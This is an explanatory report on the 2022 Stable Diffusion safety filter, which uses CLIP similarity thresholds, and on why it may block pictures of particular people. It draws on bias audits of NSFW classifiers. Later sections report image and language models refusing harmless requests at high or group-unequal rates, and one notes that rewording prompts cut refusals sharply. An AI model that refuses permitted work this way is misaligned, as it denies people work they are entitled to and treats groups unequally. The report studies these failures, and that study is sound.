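In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP models on photographs that show only faces, with no uniform or workplace to suggest an occupation. The models still linked faces of different sexes and races to different jobs. The researchers then searched LAION-400M for captions containing both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. For "nurse", 69% of the pronouns were female, and for "CEO", 74% were male. They suggest this imbalance may explain what the models had learned.

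Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, put the idea to a much larger test. They used software to label the apparent gender of about 200 million people in the collection's pictures. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions used the word, leaving out pictures that showed both sexes. They then measured how much closer the word lay to pictures of women than to pictures of men in CLIP models trained on the same collection:

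d = (mean similarity to women's pictures − mean similarity to men's pictures) / standard deviation

A straight line relating the first measure to the second explained 57% to 71% of the variation in d, depending on the test pictures. The pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models. Simple counts of what appears with what can therefore predict much of CLIP's associations with gender.

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that part of the remainder comes from indirect links, in which a word picks up an association from other words that often accompany it. Trump's name might then become linked to "nsfw" because captions about him share vocabulary with captions that use the label, even if his name doesn't often appear beside it.

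Their attempt to repeat the analysis for race was inconclusive because too few pictures of non-white people appeared with each word. This shortage could be worse for a single person and a single label. Recent work has mostly measured groups, either for this reason or for privacy, and studies that vary individual names tend to look only at text. *What is in a name?* (2025) reports that replacing the names of people in a text changes its embedding, even when the old and new names come from the same country. In Stable Diffusion, the filter never receives a name, so such an effect could occur only through the generator.

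### How much of this applies to the pictures of Trump

The filter's encoder almost certainly recognises Trump, since it can identify many less famous people. CLIP is also known to learn associations from captions, at least for genders and occupations, and the inversion study suggests that it learns sexual associations with some actresses.

That CLIP learned an association between Trump and "nsfw" is an inference. Only OpenAI could check how often the label appeared with his pictures in the original training data. Anyone with the captions of LAION-400M could make the same count for Trump and Biden, and Hintersdorf and colleagues have already searched all of those captions for the names of more than 500 celebrities. The count would be a useful hint, although LAION-400M is not the dataset OpenAI used.

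If there is an association, it may have little to do with sex. People put "nsfw" on swearing and gore as well as nudity, and they call an interview "uncensored" when nobody has cut it. They could easily use both words about a president who provokes as much anger and mockery as Trump. This would fit the fact that "nude" and "naked" are not among the concepts that Rando and colleagues list for the blocked pictures. It would also mean that a list meant to catch nudity was picking up political controversy.

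The eight black squares out of 15 could still have a simpler cause, such as more bare skin or tighter cropping in the pictures of Trump. Testing photographs of Trump and Biden in suits would help separate the explanations, because they show almost no skin and involve no generator. If CLIP consistently placed Trump's photographs closer to "nsfw" than Biden's, an association between Trump himself and sexual content would be much more likely.

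## How does a small difference in similarity become a large difference in blocking?

If a content label accompanies one politician's pictures ten times as often as it accompanies pictures in general, CLIP might place his pictures about 0.023 closer to that label on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. Even a shift this small can push many pictures over the filter's thresholds. Nearly all of CLIP's similarities between pictures and texts, whether or not the two belong together, lie within a narrow band, and the thresholds are in the middle of it.

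### Why the similarities are low and close together

Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026), in *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards*, measured such similarities with ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP in the filter. They generated pictures of roadwork accidents from 75 official injury reports. The pictures had an average similarity of 0.243 to their own reports and 0.178 to reports of other accidents. Both groups had a standard deviation of about 0.04, so they overlap heavily. The filter's thresholds, from 0.18 to 0.22, all lie between the two averages.

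The mismatched pairs were unusually alike because everything in the study was about roadworks. Harmless pictures must usually score well below 0.178 with words such as "nude". Otherwise, the filter would block far more than the 1% to 5% that Leu and colleagues found.

Even a picture and its matching text score low because CLIP places pictures and texts in separate regions of its embedding space. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported this separation and named it the modality gap (a modality is a type of data, such as images or text). All the embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. Each region is also narrow. Two random pictures had an average similarity of 0.47, and two random captions 0.51.

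These figures are enough for a rough estimate of how similar an unrelated picture and caption will be. The average similarity within a region is about the squared length of its centre, so for the picture centre p and the text centre q,

p · q = (‖p‖² + ‖q‖² − ‖p − q‖²) / 2 ≈ (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²) / 2 ≈ 0.15

A picture and a caption therefore start at about 0.15 before they have anything in common. A perfect match doesn't take them much higher. Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024), in *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, found that pictures typically scored about 0.25 with their correct label, while the labels scored about 0.75 with unrelated labels. (Every label began with "This is a photo of a", which probably accounts for some of the resemblance.)

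CLIP's training does little to correct this, because it only compares similarities with one another. If every similarity s rises by the same amount c, the probability of the true caption stays the same:

exp(m(s + c)) / Σₖ exp(m(sₖ + c)) = exp(ms) / Σₖ exp(msₖ)

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay et al., 2026) shows that the training error falls almost to zero once every picture is closer to its own caption than to any other, even if a wide gap remains between pictures and captions overall. So CLIP learns to rank captions, and a similarity score of 0.19 has no fixed meaning by itself.

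Researchers still disagree about where the gap comes from. Liang and colleagues attribute it both to the random starting weights, which put the two encoders' outputs in different places, and to the training itself. When they started a model with almost no gap (0.04), the gap grew to 0.75 during training. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), Mager, Nassar and Hansen gave two identical image encoders the same starting weights and trained them on pairs of views of the same handwritten digits. With the multiplier m at 100, as in CLIP, the two sets of embeddings overlapped at the start but separated immediately. A gap can evidently form without different starting weights or different types of data.

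*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including mismatched pairs and too little training. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), the distance between the two centres accounts for most, but not all, of the separation. The cause makes little difference to a filter with fixed thresholds.

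The size of the gap between image and text embeddings affects how CLIP labels pictures, and can affect groups of people unequally. Liang and colleagues repeated OpenAI's test of how often CLIP gives faces a degrading label, then widened the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 without changing the pictures. The rate fell from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces, from 2.8% to 2.0% for Latino faces and from 1.1% to 1.0% for black faces.

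### Pictures and words that score high with everything

The similarity between a picture x and a text t splits exactly into four parts:

x · t = p · q + (x − p) · q + p · (t − q) + (x − p) · (t − q)

The first part is the general level of about 0.15. The second depends on how close this picture is to texts in general, and the third on how close this text is to pictures in general. Only the fourth reflects what this picture and this text specifically share. Because each concept has its own threshold, the filter can adjust for the third part but not the second. A picture that is close to texts in general will also be closer to "nude".

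A related problem in search engines and recommendation systems is hubness, the tendency of a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) showed in *Hubs in Space* that hubness is a general property of data with many dimensions. They scattered 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another. In three dimensions most points had counts near the average, which is always five, but in 100 dimensions a few had very high counts and many had almost none.

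The popular points were those nearest the centre of the data. A point near the centre is, on average, closer to the other points in any number of dimensions, but this advantage largely determines its popularity only when there are many dimensions. The rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the centre was −0.02 in three dimensions and −0.87 in 100.

CLIP has hubs too. *NeighborRetr* (2025) counted how often each picture was among the 15 closest to a set of text queries, and found both hubs and many pictures that almost never appeared. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) reports the same pattern for videos, including in a system built on CLIP. In *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025), Pan, Wang and colleagues attribute hubs to neural networks crowding their embeddings into a narrow core, and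 describe the problem as unresolved.

Strictly speaking, the term "hubness" does not fit the Stable Diffusion filter. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness does not occur when one counts all neighbours within a fixed distance, and the filter's threshold is a fixed distance. But the cause of hubness still applies to the filter, because some embeddings are closer than others to everything.

Goodge and colleagues tested this cause more directly. They tried to detect pictures outside a permitted class, such as "dog", by checking whether each picture was close enough to the class label. They also measured each picture's average similarity to 1,850 assorted labels. Pictures of other things passed as dogs much more often if they were close to labels in general. In a safety filter, where a match blocks the picture, the same error would produce a black square. The test pictures showed animals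 and vehicles, so it is an open question whether pictures of some people are closer to texts in general.

Some words also score higher than others. Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, found that phrases containing "person" scored high even when they had nothing to do with the categories being sorted. The correlation between a word's frequency and its average score was only 0.09, although they had suspected that common words score higher. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found that when they pushed pictures and texts together to close the gap, too many pictures went to a few labels. The labels' positions relative to the gap largely predicted which ones.

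Closeness to texts in general does not seem to explain the matches for the pictures of Trump alone. It would raise all 17 scores together, so the reported matches would probably include "sexual", which has the lowest threshold. "Sexual" is not among them, although it may score lower than the others with every picture.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose harmless pictures of person A have an average similarity of 0.165 to some concept, with a standard deviation of 0.015, and the scores follow a bell curve. A threshold of 0.19 is 1.67 standard deviations above the average, so the filter blocks about 5% of the pictures. Person B's scores have the same spread, but their average is 0.192, just over the threshold, so the filter blocks about 55%. A difference of 0.027 in average similarity, or about 1.6 degrees of angle, makes the blocking rate more than eleven times as high.

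The effect of a shift depends on where the pictures start:

| Average similarity (invented) | Share blocked at a threshold of 0.19 |
|---|---|
| 0.150 | 0.4% |
| 0.160 | 2% |
| 0.170 | 9% |
| 0.180 | 25% |
| 0.190 | 50% |
| 0.200 | 75% |

The developers set their thresholds to two decimal places, so the smallest change they could make corresponds to a whole row of this table. If person A's pictures also match a special care concept, the threshold effectively drops to 0.18 and the filter blocks 16% of them instead of 5%. A shift in similarity of 0.023, the size suggested by the tenfold difference in captions, would raise the share blocked from 5% to about 45%.

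The result depends on the spread, which is a guess. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the filter would block 20% of A's pictures and 53% of B's, which is less than a threefold difference. The roadwork pictures varied by more than that, but they were compared with many different texts. Pictures of one person made from one prompt, all compared with the same word, should vary less.

The same arithmetic affects how to read the swimming-pool test. If the spread were 0.015 and only "nsfw" mattered, a blocking rate between 27% and 79% would correspond to an average similarity between 0.181 and 0.202. The eight black squares show that the pictures of Trump lie near a threshold, but they are weak evidence of how far those pictures are from the pictures of everyone else.

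A swimsuit presumably makes anyone's pictures more similar to the filter's concepts. If it raises everyone's similarity from around 0.13 to around 0.17, an existing difference between two people will start to produce black squares. The filter might block no pictures of the same two people in business suits, even though the difference in similarity is just as large. Likewise, the absence of black squares for Biden and Cruz doesn't show that CLIP treats them alike.

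### Seventeen chances to be wrong

The example has only one concept, while the filter blocks a picture if any of 17 scores is too high. Suppose that each concept alone would block 5% of some person's harmless pictures. If the 17 results were independent, the share of pictures blocked would be

1 − 0.95¹⁷ = 0.58

or 58%. If all 17 concepts always agreed, it would be 5%. The truth must lie somewhere in between, because the concepts overlap in meaning and a picture close to "nude" will usually be close to "naked" too. Two of them, "nipples" and "visible nipples", have a cosine similarity of 0.95 according to Rando and colleagues.

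The share of pictures blocked depends heavily on how much the scores move together. If the scores followed bell curves and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the filter would block about 32% of the pictures. With a correlation of 0.8, it would block about 18%. We can't calculate the correlation from the similarity between the words, because some of what any two texts have in common adds the same amount to every picture's score. To measure it, we would have to run the filter on many harmless pictures and record all 17 scores. The blocked pictures of Trump suggest that the scores are only partly correlated, since those pictures did not all match the same set of concepts.

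A longer list of concepts also makes it more likely that one of CLIP's odd associations will get a harmless picture blocked. With 17 concepts and thousands of public figures, there are tens of thousands of pairs of a person and a concept, and a shift of two or three hundredths in the similarity of any one pair can be enough.

### Words that label rather than describe

The words matched by the pictures of Trump are all labels, possibly because labels make poor detectors. Pictures tagged "nude" have something visible in common, but pictures tagged "nsfw" might show nudity, a wound or an obscene slogan. The embedding of "nsfw" may therefore point towards a mixture of these, and a picture could come close to it by resembling any one of them.

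This is a hypothesis, because Allingham and colleagues show that some phrases score high for reasons unrelated to the task but did not compare labels with descriptions. There is also a reasonable case for including labels. Much of what people tag "nsfw" is presumably pornography, so CLIP may well have learned to connect the word mainly with nudity. Descriptive words can also match the wrong images, as "nude" did with the abstract images.

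Another weakness of the 17 concepts is that they are all bare words or very short phrases. Captions are seldom a single word, and CLIP is less accurate with text unlike its training captions. Allingham and colleagues report that a smaller version of CLIP correctly sorted 64.2% of a standard set of photographs using bare category names, and 66.9% when "A photo of" came before each name. Chowers and colleagues report that changing the wording around the category name can lower a model's accuracy by more than 6%. The words "nsfw", "uncensored" and "nude" share a threshold, which would suit all three only if harmless pictures scored about equally with each.

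## Which other people are wrongly flagged more often?

The Stable Diffusion filter wrongly blocks photographs of women more often than photographs of men, children more often than adults, and people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. Leu and colleagues measured these differences in their 2024 audit, using 22,734 harmless photographs of people. The differences depend on the photographs and the type of filter, and they are much too small to explain why the filter blocked about half of the pictures of Trump.

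### The audit of three classifiers

Leu and colleagues compared the Stable Diffusion filter with two other NSFW classifiers. LAION released one of them with a later collection of five billion image-text pairs. It uses the same CLIP image encoder but feeds the embedding to a small neural network. That network learned what counts as NSFW from about 242,000 example pictures, so it doesn't compare pictures with fixed words. The other classifier is a conventional image-recognition network that doesn't use CLIP.

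The photographs came from GCC, a collection that Google gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes. Annotators had already recorded the apparent sex and skin tone of the people in them and, for GCC, their apparent age. Leu and colleagues kept only photographs in which everyone belonged to the same group. On GCC, the three classifiers had these false positive rates:

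| Group | Photographs | Stable Diffusion filter | Trained CLIP classifier | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4,037 | 5.5% | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| Men | 7,069 | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Lighter skin | 8,607 | 5.2% | 8.4% | 0.7% |
| Darker skin | 1,048 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Children (0–14) | 745 | 9.1% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Young people (15–29) | 2,535 | 6.8% | 12.3% | 0.9% |
| Adults (30–64) | 2,980 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
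| Seniors (65 or over) | 223 | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |

The Stable Diffusion filter blocked 4.7% of the GCC photographs, and the trained CLIP classifier blocked 7.5%. On a control set of 11,685 photographs without people, the Stable Diffusion filter blocked 1.1%, while the trained classifier flagged one picture. Almost all of the trained classifier's mistakes therefore involve people, while the Stable Diffusion filter also wrongly blocks many pictures of objects and scenery.

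The trained classifier was 28 times as likely to flag a harmless picture of women as one of men. For the Stable Diffusion filter, the ratio on GCC was only about 1.3. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0005), but it disappears on MSCOCO, where the filter blocked 1.2% of photographs of women (45 of 3,611) and of men (99 of 8,017). Perhaps GCC has more pictures of women in swimwear or revealing dresses. If so, the filter may be reacting more to how websites present women than to women as such.

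The skin-tone gap is more consistent. The filter blocked pictures of lighter-skinned people more often than pictures of darker-skinned people in both collections (5.2% versus 1.6% in GCC, and 1.6% versus 0.7% in MSCOCO). Leu and colleagues urge caution because their data contain about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. The figure for darker skin is less precise as a result, with only about 17 blocked photographs in GCC, but a gap this large would still be very unlikely by chance. The audit did not control for clothing, pose or setting, which could explain the gap.

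Children had the highest rate of wrong flags with the Stable Diffusion filter. This is partly by design, because the filter tightens all 17 thresholds when a picture matches a special care concept such as "young child". Leu and colleagues do not mention this rule and call the reason unclear. With the trained CLIP classifier, children ranked third of the four age groups in their results, although they write that children had the highest or second-highest rate with every classifier.

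### What the classifiers react to

Leu and colleagues made heat maps showing which parts of wrongly flagged photographs mattered most. For the trained CLIP classifier, that was nearly always a face, usually a woman's. In one photograph, it was the face of a woman standing next to a man who was showing much more skin. The classifier flagged few men, and many of them had features that the researchers describe as feminine or gender-nonconforming.

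Women's faces also appeared in the heat maps for the Stable Diffusion filter, but less prominently. Food was a more distinctive trigger for this filter. When the conventional network flagged people eating, it concentrated on the mouth and the area around it, whereas the Stable Diffusion filter concentrated on the food. Neither of the other classifiers flagged any pictures of food alone.

Leu and colleagues believed the filter's list of concepts was still secret, but they suspected that some of the concepts stood for things shaped like sausages and bananas. The list does include words for genitals, which makes it much easier to understand why the filter flagged those foods.

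The two CLIP-based filters use the same image encoder but make quite different mistakes. The trained classifier relies far more than the 17 concepts do on whatever CLIP has learned about women's faces. Filters may also differ in how much they rely on what CLIP has learned about particular people. Even if CLIP associates Trump with "nsfw", a filter that used the embeddings of his pictures differently might let them through.

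### Mistakes the audit could not measure

The audit measured only false positives. Leu and colleagues had no reliable collection of explicit pictures and had ethical concerns about downloading one, so they could not tell how many violations each classifier misses, or whether it misses more for some groups. A classifier can look good on false positives because it rarely flags anything. For example, *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* compared three classifiers. Private Detector, made by the dating app Bumble, wrongly flagged the fewest nude artworks, but it caught only 72% of pornographic pictures, while the other two caught about 95%.

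The audit also counts every flagged photograph as a mistake, although Leu and colleagues describe some of the pictures as having "a more sexually explicit tone", and reasonable people might disagree about a few of those. The annotators judged people's sex and skin tone by appearance, using two categories for each, and did not ask the people themselves.

How much a false positive rate matters depends on the use. Schramowski thought the Stable Diffusion filter's rate was too high for research on subtle changes to pictures, but still considered the filter suitable for warning users. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) also rejected the filter. Two people labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe, and the filter agreed with them on only 59%, compared with 89.2% for OpenAI's Moderation API. The other 41% includes both false positives and missed violations, which would include any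 violent or gory pictures, since none of the filter's concepts cover them.

Filters can also miss violations more often for some groups than for others. In *Harm is not Universal* (2026), experts on disability checked 2,400 generated pictures against guidelines specific to two disability communities. About a third of the pictures broke the guidelines (32.2% for one community and 37.5% for the other), but two newer filters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, had passed them all.

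### Why a group average says little about one person

In the audit, the Stable Diffusion filter blocked 4.1% of harmless photographs of men, 5.8% of those of people over 65 and 5.2% of those of people with light skin. Trump belongs to all three groups, so these rates would suggest that the filter blocks about one in twenty harmless photographs of him. The estimate is the same for Biden and also about one in twenty for Penelope Cruz, although neither of their names produced any blocked pictures in the swimming-pool test.

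Leu and colleagues tested ordinary photographs. A swimsuit might raise everyone's rate of wrongful flags well above one in twenty, but it can't explain why the rates differ between two people who belong to the same groups and wear the same clothes. Explaining that requires knowing how much rates vary within a group, which an average doesn't show.

Suppose the filter blocks 4% of the harmless pictures of 990 men and 50% of those of ten other men. With the same number of pictures of each man, the average is

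(990 × 4% + 10 × 50%) / 1,000 = 4.46%

If the filter also blocked 4.46% of the pictures of each of 1,000 women, an audit by sex would find no difference between the average rates for men and women, even though the filter blocks half of the pictures of ten of the men. Removing those ten would lower the men's average by less than half a percentage point.

The gap between 5.5% for women and 4.1% for men in GCC doesn't show how the difference is spread among women. Every woman could have a slightly higher rate than a comparable man. But the women's average would also be about 5.5% if 97% of women had the men's rate and the other 3% had a rate of 50%, since 0.97 × 4.1% + 0.03 × 50% ≈ 5.5%.

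Having more photographs does not settle this if each shows a different person. With one picture per person, the only thing an auditor can estimate is the average, p̄. With two pictures of each person, the variation begins to show:

share of people with both pictures blocked = p̄² + Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of the rate between people. (This assumes that the two pictures have nothing in common except the person.) If all 1,000 men in the example had a rate of 4.46%, about two of them would have both pictures blocked. With the ten unlucky men among them, the number would be about four. That difference is too small to notice in practice, so an audit would need many pictures of each person. GCC is no help here, because its captions do not name people.

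The study of nude artworks shows how an average can hide a much higher rate for one individual, although the individuals here are painters rather than the people in the pictures. All three of its classifiers flagged the same 81 of 3,173 artworks, or 2.6%. They all flagged 11 of Zinaida Serebriakova's 53 works, or 21%, but only 3 of Amedeo Modigliani's 54. If Serebriakova's paintings were flagged at the same rate as everyone else's, about one would be among the 81. The researchers picked her out because she had the most flagged works, and some painter would have the most even by chance, but chance would very rarely produce 11.

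Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of harmless photographs of named people. The inversion study of film and music stars comes closest, but it used pictures made to match CLIP's embedding of each name.

### Whether other classifiers show the same pattern

The bias against women is common, but it isn't an unavoidable result of judging pictures by computer. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) tested the GCC photographs on several vision-language models, which examine a picture and explain their decision in words. Two models were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women. In the study of nude artworks, two classifiers wrongly flagged female nudes more often than male nudes (8.3% against 5.5%, and 7.7% against 4.5%), while the third had almost equal rates of 35.0% for women and 35.7% for men.

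Companies have disputed such findings about their own products. In 2023 the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann found that commercial image tools tended to rate pictures of women as more sexually suggestive. In the Pulitzer Center's version of the story, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that initial results did not suggest a disproportionately higher false positive rate for women. Both could be right if women appear in more borderline pictures, because a tool might then give them higher scores on average without making more mistakes about them.

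This uncertainty affects research that uses NSFW classifiers as measuring tools. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examines pictures from CivitAI, a site where people share image generators and their output. The site had rated 85.4% of the pictures of women above its mildest level, compared with 73.7% of the pictures of men. The paper cites Leu and colleagues in acknowledging that part of that gap may come from the classifiers behind the ratings. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), Doh, Gulati and colleagues give a similar warning about the detector they used to study how much skin appears in generated pictures.

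Some vision-language models also refuse to discuss pictures of some ethnic groups more often than others. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models refused to answer questions about a person in a photograph. Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of the pictures of Asian people and 35.4% of those of Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused for 64.7% of the pictures of Asian people and 49.1% of those of Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused for 2.2% or less of the pictures of each group. Many of Qwen2-VL's refusals included a statement that one should not judge people by their appearance, so a safeguard against prejudice can lead to unequal treatment.

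### Whose pictures disappear from training data

Filters also affect which pictures later models learn from. Many developers, like the makers of LAION-400M, use CLIP to discard web pictures that don't match their captions well enough. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million picture-caption pairs from the CommonPool collection. They used ViT-L/14 and kept the top 30% of pairs, those with a similarity above 0.243.

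Researchers ran 100,000 of the pictures through Amazon's face-analysis software and studied the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The filter dropped pictures of older women at higher rates than pictures of older men, but dropped pictures of boys more often than pictures of girls. It also removed captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" more often than captions naming other identities, and it favoured material from Western countries.

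Unlike a safety filter, this filter removes pictures whose similarity to a text is too low rather than too high. If CLIP placed women's pictures closer to all texts, the safety filter would remove them more often and this filter would remove them less often. Both filters removed them more often, so the explanation must be more specific. For example, CLIP may place women's pictures closer to sexual words but further from their actual captions. The two studies used different pictures, so this is only a rough comparison.

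Hong and colleagues point out that fairness between groups is not enough when people belong to several groups at once, or when their groups are unknown. They could not study individuals because they relied on software to guess each person's sex, age and race.

Developers still filter training data for explicit pictures. *MONET* (2026), which describes a collection of more than 100 million pictures for training generators, reports removing every picture that at least one of several NSFW detectors flagged. This removed 1.19 million pictures, including some false positives that the developers knowingly accepted. One of the detectors came from Bumble, whose Private Detector was harsher on female nudes than on male ones in the study of artworks. Under this rule, one biased detector can cause a picture to be removed even if none of the others flag it.

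### When the system knows the name

Text models receive the name in a prompt, unlike the Stable Diffusion filter. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested how often text models refused to write about 50 British members of parliament (MPs). The sample had 20 Labour members, 20 Conservatives and 10 from other parties, with equal numbers of women and men in each group. The researchers used the same 20 prompts for every MP, changing only the name. Most prompts asked for news stories or posts about invented scandals, such as an arrest for drug possession.

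Only three of the 13 models refused often enough to compare: Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are out of date. All three refused more often for women than for men, and more often for Labour MPs than for Conservatives or others. On average, Labour women had the highest refusal rate and Conservative men the lowest.

Refusals in this test usually protected the person named, because the requests were for disinformation. The Labour women were therefore the best protected, whereas a public figure gains nothing when a filter blocks their harmless pictures. With only ten Labour women in the test, one or two names that the models refused to write about especially often could also have raised the whole group's average. Williams and colleagues found that refusals across the 50 MPs roughly followed a bell curve, which makes a few extreme cases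 less likely. But random variation would also produce a bell curve, so this does not show that each name had its own stable rate.

Newer systems still refuse unevenly when a request names a group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that text models refused most often for requests about Jews or Muslims and least often for requests about Taoists. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers asked GPT and Gemini to edit photographs to change the person's apparent identity. The models refused more often when the requested identity was "gay" than "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or White ones.

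Politics can have an even larger effect. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political prompts about China, 66% of those about Taiwan and 50% of those about Russia, but fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking countries. The prompts' language varied by country, so it may have mattered as much as the subject. Google's Imagen 3 produced a picture for every prompt.

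## Do newer filters have the same fault, and what reduces it?

Some current image services judge pictures against a written policy instead of a list of forbidden words, so a single odd association inside CLIP should matter less than it did in 2022. But nobody appears to have run the swimming-pool test on any of them, and the companies publish almost nothing about how often they block harmless pictures. Many services also check the prompt before making a picture, and because the prompt can include a person's name, this check can treat people differently in a more direct way.

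### What image services use in 2026

The Stable Diffusion filter is still in use. Replicate, a company that runs AI models for developers, hosts the original as Ozoani's *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* and a modified version as littletry's *nsfw-filter-custom*, which users have run about 1,300 times. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added the filter to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which succeeds the 2022 generator and does not refuse any requests by itself.

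Replicate also turns on a safety checker when people use its website to run SDXL or Flux, two later families of image generators. Replicate's *Safety checking* says the checker can flag safe pictures and explains how developers can turn it off, but does not identify the classifier.

Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux, supplies filters with its downloadable model FLUX.2 [dev]. According to the model card, which Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]* reproduces, the filters check prompts and pictures for NSFW material and intellectual property infringement. The licence requires users to run filters or review the pictures by hand. On its own service, the company combines in-house filters with others from Hive and Microsoft, and it doesn't explain how any of them determine what to block. It has since added FLUX 3 to that service.

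OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a language model that reads each request and can refuse it before the generator starts. A second model, which handles both text and pictures and is trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, then checks everything that goes into the generator. It also checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested this system on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The main version of the generator made a safe picture for 77.0% of them, the checks blocked 21.9%, and a forbidden picture got through for 1.09%. The card has no corresponding figure for harmless requests, so a system that refused every request would get a perfect score. The same is true of Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), which reports on nearly 4,000 prompts, all of them attempts to obtain sexual pictures of children or of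 people who had not consented.

OpenAI has moved on to version 2.6, which has its own card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. Stability AI tells customers that it checks prompts and pictures, that false positives "may occur occasionally", and that it doesn't charge for pictures it blurs by mistake. It doesn't disclose its method or how often false positives occur.

### How often services refuse harmless requests

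OVERT is the largest test of how often image services refuse harmless requests, although the services tested are now at least a generation old. Cheng and colleagues took harmless questions that earlier researchers had written to confuse text models, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn them into requests for pictures. The existing questions about violence and discrimination were too mild, so Gemini wrote new requests for those categories. One of the resulting requests is for a tutorial on setting off fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game *Minecraft*.

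Gemini then removed requests it classified as harmful. People checked 100 requests in each of the nine categories. In every category, more than 92% of those that Gemini had passed were harmless. The researchers also ran each request through another model, Chameleon, eight times and kept the ones it refused often enough. This left 4,600 harmless requests, to which they added 1,785 harmful ones.

They tested the services on 1,800 of the harmless requests, 200 per category (100 for the web version of DALL-E 3, which they had to check by hand):

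| Service | Harmless requests refused | Of these, sexual content | Of these, individuals' privacy | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, web version | 51.7% | 36.5% | 88.0% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.0% | 14.5% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| DALL-E 3, developer version | 18.5% | 34.0% | 7.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the 2022 filter | 2.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 3.0% |

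These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers selected requests that look suspicious. A few of the refusals may also have been right. Three vision-language models classified, by vote, between 5% and 11% of the pictures that each service did produce as harmful.

The refusal rates of the two versions of DALL-E 3 differ by 33 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used the same filters for both but set stricter rules for the general public. If they are right, the refusal rate depends at least as much on a company's policy as on the type of filter.

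The privacy column is the most relevant to names. It covers requests that touch on sensitive information about individuals, and a finished picture would seldom show that the request was of this kind. The web version of DALL-E 3 refused 88% of these requests and Imagen 3 refused 36%. Both check the prompt, so most of these refusals probably happened at that stage. The Stable Diffusion filter, which checks only the picture, refused none. FLUX1.1 Pro complicates this explanation because it refused 14.5%, although Cheng and colleagues describe its filter as a check on finished pictures. They could observe only whether a service refused, so they could not tell whether refusals by DALL-E 3 or Imagen 3 came from the prompt check or the picture check.

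The 2022 filter refused only 2.0% of harmless requests, but it also let through nearly all of the harmful ones. Its list of concepts does not cover most of the nine categories, and even for sexual content, which the list does cover, the filter let through 83.5% of harmful requests. The 2.0% average also does not show how the filter treats pictures of Trump, because Cheng and colleagues did not repeat requests with different names.

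Prompt checks can refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones. The web version of DALL-E 3 refused 74% of the harmless requests about illegal activities and 67% of the harmful ones. In one pair of prompts, a service refused a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted a realistic picture of people doing the same thing in a warehouse.

A service can try to avoid such refusals by rewording harmless requests before it checks them. When Cheng and colleagues tried this on the requests about illegal activities, refusals by the web version of DALL-E 3 fell from 74% to 3%. However, only 44% of the reworded requests kept their original meaning, and a user gains little from a picture of something else.

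### An earlier audit with 161 prompts

Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, tried 161 prompts on each of five systems: Midjourney, DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, and three from Stability AI. Most prompts asked for a realistic portrait of someone in a socially stigmatized group or situation. The systems interfered with about 24% of the 805 attempts, most often by rejecting the prompt.

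Some of the prompt checks evidently looked for single words. Every system rejected any prompt containing "nude", including one for a picture of museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. Stability AI's systems and Midjourney produced some nudes in the style of famous paintings when the prompt didn't contain the word.

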